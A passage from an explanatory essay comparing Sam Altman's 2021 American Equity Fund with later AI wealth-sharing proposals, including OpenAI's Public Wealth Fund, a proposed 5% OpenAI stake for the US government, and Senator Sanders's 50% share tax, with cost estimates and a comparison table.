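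Saez and Zucman's version of such a rule would tax a company listed in a tax haven according to the share of its sales made in countries that have the tax. At Altman's 2.5% rate, a company that moved abroad but still made 60% of its sales in America would owe 1.5% of its value a year. Moving would still save it money unless the countries where it made its other sales taxed it too.

A tax on listed companies alone would also give firms a reason to stay private. Altman would therefore let private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue build up a tax debt in shares for a limited number of years until they went public. Those that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash instead, but then someone would have to value them. Saez and Zucman would estimate the value from the prices of similar listed companies, or take payment in shares. Payment in shares largely avoids the valuation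 problem, because a company can hand over 2.5% of its shares without knowing what they are worth.

The fund would pay nothing to people in other countries, even though AI might take their jobs too. Jenny Xiao, another participant, pointed out that many developing countries had caught up by offering cheap labour, which rich countries would no longer need. Altman said that the world would eventually need a global solution and that America could try a prototype. He suggested, with low confidence, that poor countries might gain most from AI because so many things would get cheaper. But Gale expected resources to flow toward the countries that led in AI until there was a global solution. A revenue test would add to this flow if it taxed foreign companies on their American sales and the money went only to Americans.

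### Shares or cash?

Ben Garfinkel of GovAI asked why the fund should hand out shares when it could tax capital and pay people in cash. Gale thought the choice would make little difference at first but might matter over ten or twenty years, because people are more likely to save shares than cash, and many Americans own no shares.

Altman answered that people given $3,000 will resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon's shares rise by 25%, but will be pleased if they were given an Amazon share instead. He compared this with Silicon Valley, where employees paid partly in shares care more about their company's long-term success.

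Both answers depend on people keeping the shares. Silicon Valley employees usually have a salary to live on and have to wait before they can sell. Someone who had lost all income from work would probably sell at once to pay the rent, and the buyers would be people with spare savings. New shares would arrive every year, but for the poorest recipients the plan would work much like a cash payment. The amount would also be unsteady, because a stock market crash that halved share prices would halve the larger part of the payment.

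A public fund could keep the shares instead and pay people from the dividends. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues for a large public stake of this kind, which would also give the public influence over how companies behave. Altman told the seminar that he did not believe in "paternalistic institutions deciding what people need". His version leaves more choice to individuals but gives them little say in the companies, because millions of small shareholders rarely act together.

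### Should AI change the tax system?

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, reject the idea that AI calls for a new tax system. They argue that workers and owners have kept roughly stable shares of income through a century of labour-saving inventions, and that higher share prices will produce revenue anyway when investors sell and pay tax on their gains. They also warn against special aid for workers displaced by AI. An existing American programme for workers displaced by trade reaches few of the people it is meant for, partly because it is hard to prove why someone lost a job.

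Their article mentions Altman's later call to cut taxes on workers, but not the fund. Some of their objections do not apply to the fund, because it would tax large companies in every industry and pay all citizens, regardless of why any of them had lost work. But their warning against penalising investment does. And if labour's share of income stays stable, as they expect, the main reason for such a large new tax disappears.

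Korinek and Lockwood accept that AI may shrink the income from work, but they rate one of Altman's two taxes much higher than the other. They separate the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum that makes it worthwhile, from anything earned above that, such as a monopoly's extra profit. The government can tax the extra without discouraging investment, but a tax on the normal return leads people to invest less. A yearly tax on market value falls on both the normal return and the extra.

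Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in a world where there is little paid work but people still do most of the consuming. Gale had made a similar suggestion at the seminar, saying that a value-added tax combined with a basic income could be more progressive than the income tax.

Their conclusion changes if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest what they earn, because a tax on human consumption would miss most of the economy. In their simplest model of that case, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, so Altman's 2.5% would be too low. They also see a case for public stakes in AI companies as insurance, since the stakes pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy.

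A narrower plan would tax only AI companies, and only once. Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025), in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose that companies that own generative AI give the public part of their equity, partly as compensation for the creative work and personal data used to train it. They reject a yearly tax because even a low rate could eventually give the public a controlling stake. Senator Bernie Sanders used their framework in a bill in June 2026, according to Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*.

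A one-time tax would dilute shareholders once instead of every year, but unlike Altman's tax, it would require the government to define an AI company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would leave the definition to the Treasury, and might include chipmakers that earn much of their revenue from AI firms. Investors might also fear that the government would take shares again, a problem Korinek and Lockwood see in any surprise tax on existing capital.

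Both plans would end up in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to argue that a tax paid in shares is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires fair payment. They answer that new shares only dilute the old ones, and note that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells. Companies might also call the share tax a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

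That rule is a greater threat to Altman's land tax, because a tax on land is the standard example of a direct tax. A state with 3% of the population would have to pay 3% of the total, however little its land was worth, so landowners in states with cheap land would face much higher rates than those in California. Altman proposed a constitutional amendment to limit his taxes, but he would probably also need one to permit a uniform 2.5% tax on land.

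## What became of the idea in Altman's later essays and in American politics?

In his 2021 interview with Altman, Ezra Klein objected that a government needs power over the owners of AI before it can tax them, and that if AI made those owners much more powerful, they would be better able to block the tax. Altman replied that transferring shares to the public would, over time, transfer power too. He also pointed to OpenAI's structure, which capped what its investors could earn.

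The first answer assumes that the tax is already law. Even then, power would shift slowly, since a tax of 2.5% a year takes about 28 years to transfer half of a company. Klein was asking about the period before that, when the owners still hold nearly everything.

The second answer is out of date. When OpenAI added its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, the outcome that "Moore's Law for Everything" describes.

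OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and it completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation still appoints the company's board. If OpenAI does moderately well, the Foundation may get more than it would have under the cap. But if profits become extremely large, most of them will now go to other shareholders.

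The new company is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider both shareholders' returns and a stated public purpose. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI now recommends this form to other AI companies.

### From taxes to cheap computing

Altman kept the forecast of cheap intelligence in his later essays but dropped the American Equity Fund. In "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Three thousand days from then is December 2032. He still worried about who would benefit, but he now saw a shortage of computing power as the main danger. According to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts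 "age of intelligence"*, he warned that if AI stayed scarce, wars could break out over it and it could become a tool for the rich. He proposed building more chips and power plants, and he did not propose a tax.

Altman wrote at the start of his 2024 essay that people are more capable than their ancestors because they benefit from what earlier generations built, and that society itself is "a form of advanced intelligence". Henry George's case for taxing land, which Altman used in 2021, relies on much the same reasoning, but in 2024 Altman didn't draw the same conclusion about AI.

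Altman came closest to his 2021 diagnosis in *Three Observations*, published in February 2025. He wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might require early intervention. He also expected the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, while the price of land might rise even more dramatically. In 2021 he had proposed a tax for this situation, but this time he suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He added that simply making intelligence as cheap as possible might achieve much the same thing.

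The essay's best-known claim is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Moore's law, which Altman here took as a doubling every 18 months, is equivalent to a 1.6-fold improvement a year. As evidence, he wrote that the price per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens fell only sixfold between the two models, from $30 at GPT-4's launch to $5 for GPT-4o 14 months later. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, cost $0.15, or 1/200 of GPT-4's launch price. Even the sixfold drop is far faster than Moore's law, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which models one treats as equivalent.

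Falling prices also make a compute budget a poor substitute for income. If costs drop tenfold a year, computing that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 next year and $1 after three years. People would get a very useful tool, but they could not sell their allowance for enough to pay the rent unless it grew as fast as prices fell.

Cheap access would not spread ownership either. Another of the three observations is that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the spending, two steps take a hundred times. So even as older AI becomes cheap for everyone to use, only a company with a great deal of capital can build the next model.

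Altman returned to the subject of abundance in "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. He predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually approach the cost of electricity, and said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Altman, 2025). At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand such queries costs about six cents. He also returned to the machines from his 2021 example of the house, imagining a first million humanoid robots that could mine, drive and run factories to make more robots.

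Altman accepted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but expected the world to get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never have afforded before, though he named none. He wanted to solve alignment first, making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it in any person, company or country. He now thought the new social contract would probably emerge through gradual changes over decades, whereas in 2021 he had treated it as a law to pass before the wealth arrived.

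By September 2025, Altman was suggesting that access to AI might become a human right. In "Abundant Intelligence", he wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that with too little computing society would have to choose between them. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. This argument suits a company that sells access to AI and needs to raise money for data centres, though it could still be right. Cheap AI helps people as consumers, but it helps them less as workers, because a translator's clients can use the same excellent AI system for pennies.

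### Altman on basic income

Altman's view of UBI moved in the same direction. He had helped fund a large American trial run by the nonprofit OpenResearch. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Results published in July 2024 showed that people who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group, which fits William Gale's remark at the GovAI seminar about a modest reduction in work. But the trial could not show what would happen if everyone received the money or if wages collapsed.

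Two months before the results came out, Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that the future might involve "universal basic compute" instead. Each person would own a slice of a future model's computing power and could use, sell or donate it. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he would want an ownership share in what AI creates, because people need to feel they are taking part. He had made the same case for shares over cash in 2021, but he no longer offered a way to make companies hand them over.

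### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

In April 2026, OpenAI itself proposed a version of Altman's fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas that it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The main idea for sharing wealth is a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

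OpenAI gave no size for the fund and left its financing open. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would provide part of the initial money, but policymakers and the companies would have to work out the details together. These omissions matter because a fund that pays out only its returns needs a lot of capital. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, it would need $5 trillion to give 250 million adults $1,000 each.

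Payroll taxes on wages fund much of America's social insurance, including Social Security pensions, so the system would lose revenue if AI moved income from workers to owners. In the paper, OpenAI suggested relying more on taxing capital, for example with higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on sustained returns from AI (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI also raised the idea of taxing automated labour and wanted incentives for companies that keep and train their workers.

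None of these taxes falls on land, so half of Altman's 2021 tax plan is gone. The other half, a tax on companies' market value, has also changed. Altman chose to tax market value because profits are easy to hide. A tax on corporate income has that weakness, and owners can postpone a tax on capital gains by not selling. The paper's proposals would be easier to add to existing law, but they return to the kinds of tax Altman had tried to avoid.

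Salvaggio considers the paper marketing in the form of policy. He notes that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports from the makers of the most advanced models, but now proposes similar measures itself. He concedes that the company may have objected to the bill's details or to regulation by a single state. He also criticises the fund, which he says would enrol every citizen in "a generative AI mutual fund" and tie social programmes to the industry's success.

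That danger depends on what the fund holds. A fall in AI shares would reduce the payments only moderately if the fund held a broad mix of companies, but far more if it were made up of gifts from AI companies, and OpenAI's paper allows for both.

OpenAI invited comments and offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund.

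### The offer of a 5% stake

Altman already had an idea for financing such a fund. Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI* reports that he first suggested a donation of OpenAI equity to the Trump administration in 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the proposed gift at 1% to 5% of the company, with no taxpayer money involved.

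President Trump confirmed the talks in June 2026. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. The government had paid $8.9 billion for its 10% of Intel, whereas OpenAI would give its shares away. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving 5% and wanted other leading AI companies to do the same. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reported that the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

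A funding round in March had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $315 for each of roughly 135 million American households. A 1% stake would be worth about $63 per household. These are one-time values, whereas the Alaska Permanent Fund, the model under discussion, pays the state's residents a yearly dividend. If a national fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each household would get about $16 a year from the larger stake.

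OpenAI may be worth more now. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported that the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $460 per household. But OpenAI had not completed the round, and it had lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion in September because investors showed less interest than it expected.

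The stake would have to grow enormously to replace wages. AI companies would have to be worth $100 trillion for a 5% stake in the industry to pay 250 million adults $1,000 each a year at the same payout rate. That is twice the value Altman gave for all American companies in 2021.

Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) suggests that giving away a little equity before OpenAI sells shares to the public costs relatively little and wins political goodwill. The timing matters less than this implies, because existing owners lose 5% of the company whenever they make the gift. An early gift does let new investors subtract it from the price they pay. OpenAI has since moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, so it still has time to make the gift before then.

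A voluntary scheme also depends on competitors taking part. If OpenAI gave up 5% and its rivals gave nothing, OpenAI's shareholders alone would pay for a benefit to the whole industry's reputation. Fortune cited a report that Trump's announcement had surprised Anthropic and that the company was not discussing equity with the administration.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) also pointed out a conflict of interest, since the government would have a financial interest in OpenAI when it decided whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. This was already a practical concern, because the White House had recently asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs. The money alone would be a weak temptation, because $42.6 billion is less than 1% of what the federal government collects in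 a year. The political temptation could be stronger, particularly if voters received a yearly payment tied to the price of AI shares.

Axios described the talks in July as very preliminary. One possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would be closer to Altman's original plan than a national fund would be, because individuals would own the shares. Most adults, however, would get nothing directly.

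### Sanders's plan to take half

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, also from June 2026, would make the transfer compulsory. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares into a public fund worth about $7 trillion. The fund would pay a yearly dividend of 5%, or $350 billion. Divided among the 250 million adults in Altman's 2021 calculation, that would be $1,400 each.

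For half of the industry to be worth $7 trillion, the companies covered must be worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI's March valuation is only 6% of that, so most of the shares would have to come from other companies.

The table uses the same 250 million adults and a 5% payout to compare the four plans.

| Plan | Who would pay | Size | Who would vote the shares | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
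| American Equity Fund (2021) | Large companies and landowners, by law | $3.4 trillion a year | Individual citizens | $13,500 |
| Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Undecided, but partly AI companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanders bill (June 2026) | AI companies, by law | About $7 trillion, once | Unsettled in early June | $1,400 |
| OpenAI stake (July 2026) | OpenAI and perhaps its rivals, by choice | $42.6 billion, once | Unsettled in early June | About $9 |

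The 2021 payment is much larger mainly because Altman's tax would collect new money every year from nearly the whole economy and pay it all out, while the newer funds would keep their shares and pay out only the returns on them.

The difference in the tax base may matter even more than the difference in size. In *Three Observations*, Altman compared AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people hardly think about the companies that make it. If he is right, much of the profit from AI will go to the banks, retailers and drug companies that use it. A fund holding only AI shares would miss that profit, while the 2021 tax on all large companies would reach it. A broadly invested Public Wealth Fund could reach it too, if someone provided the money. Sanders's bill and the OpenAI stake make more sense if a few AI companies keep most of the gains, a risk OpenAI acknowledges in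 its paper.

The plans also differ in how much control over companies they would transfer. A 5% holding rarely decides a shareholder vote, even if its shares carry votes. Half of a company would usually be enough to choose its board, so who controls the public's votes would matter as much as the dividend. Fortune reported in early June that neither the administration's plan nor Sanders's had settled who would sit on the fund's board, whether the fund would vote its shares, or how the money would reach households.

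Supporters of a large public stake, such as the LPE Project, see that power as a benefit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose framework Sanders used, preferred a one-time tax partly to avoid public control. But even a one-time tax could create public control immediately if the rate were 50%.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a form of public control that does not require owning shares: "public AI", or models that governments or other public bodies build and run for everyone. A public model would give people an alternative to OpenAI's products without making the government dependent on OpenAI's share price. But it would not pay them an income, and the government would have to go on spending to keep up with private companies.

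Klein's objection applies most directly to Sanders's bill, because Congress would have to force some of the country's richest companies to give up half their equity. The OpenAI offer avoids that conflict because the company chooses the amount, but at $16 a year per household, it would barely change the distribution of wealth.
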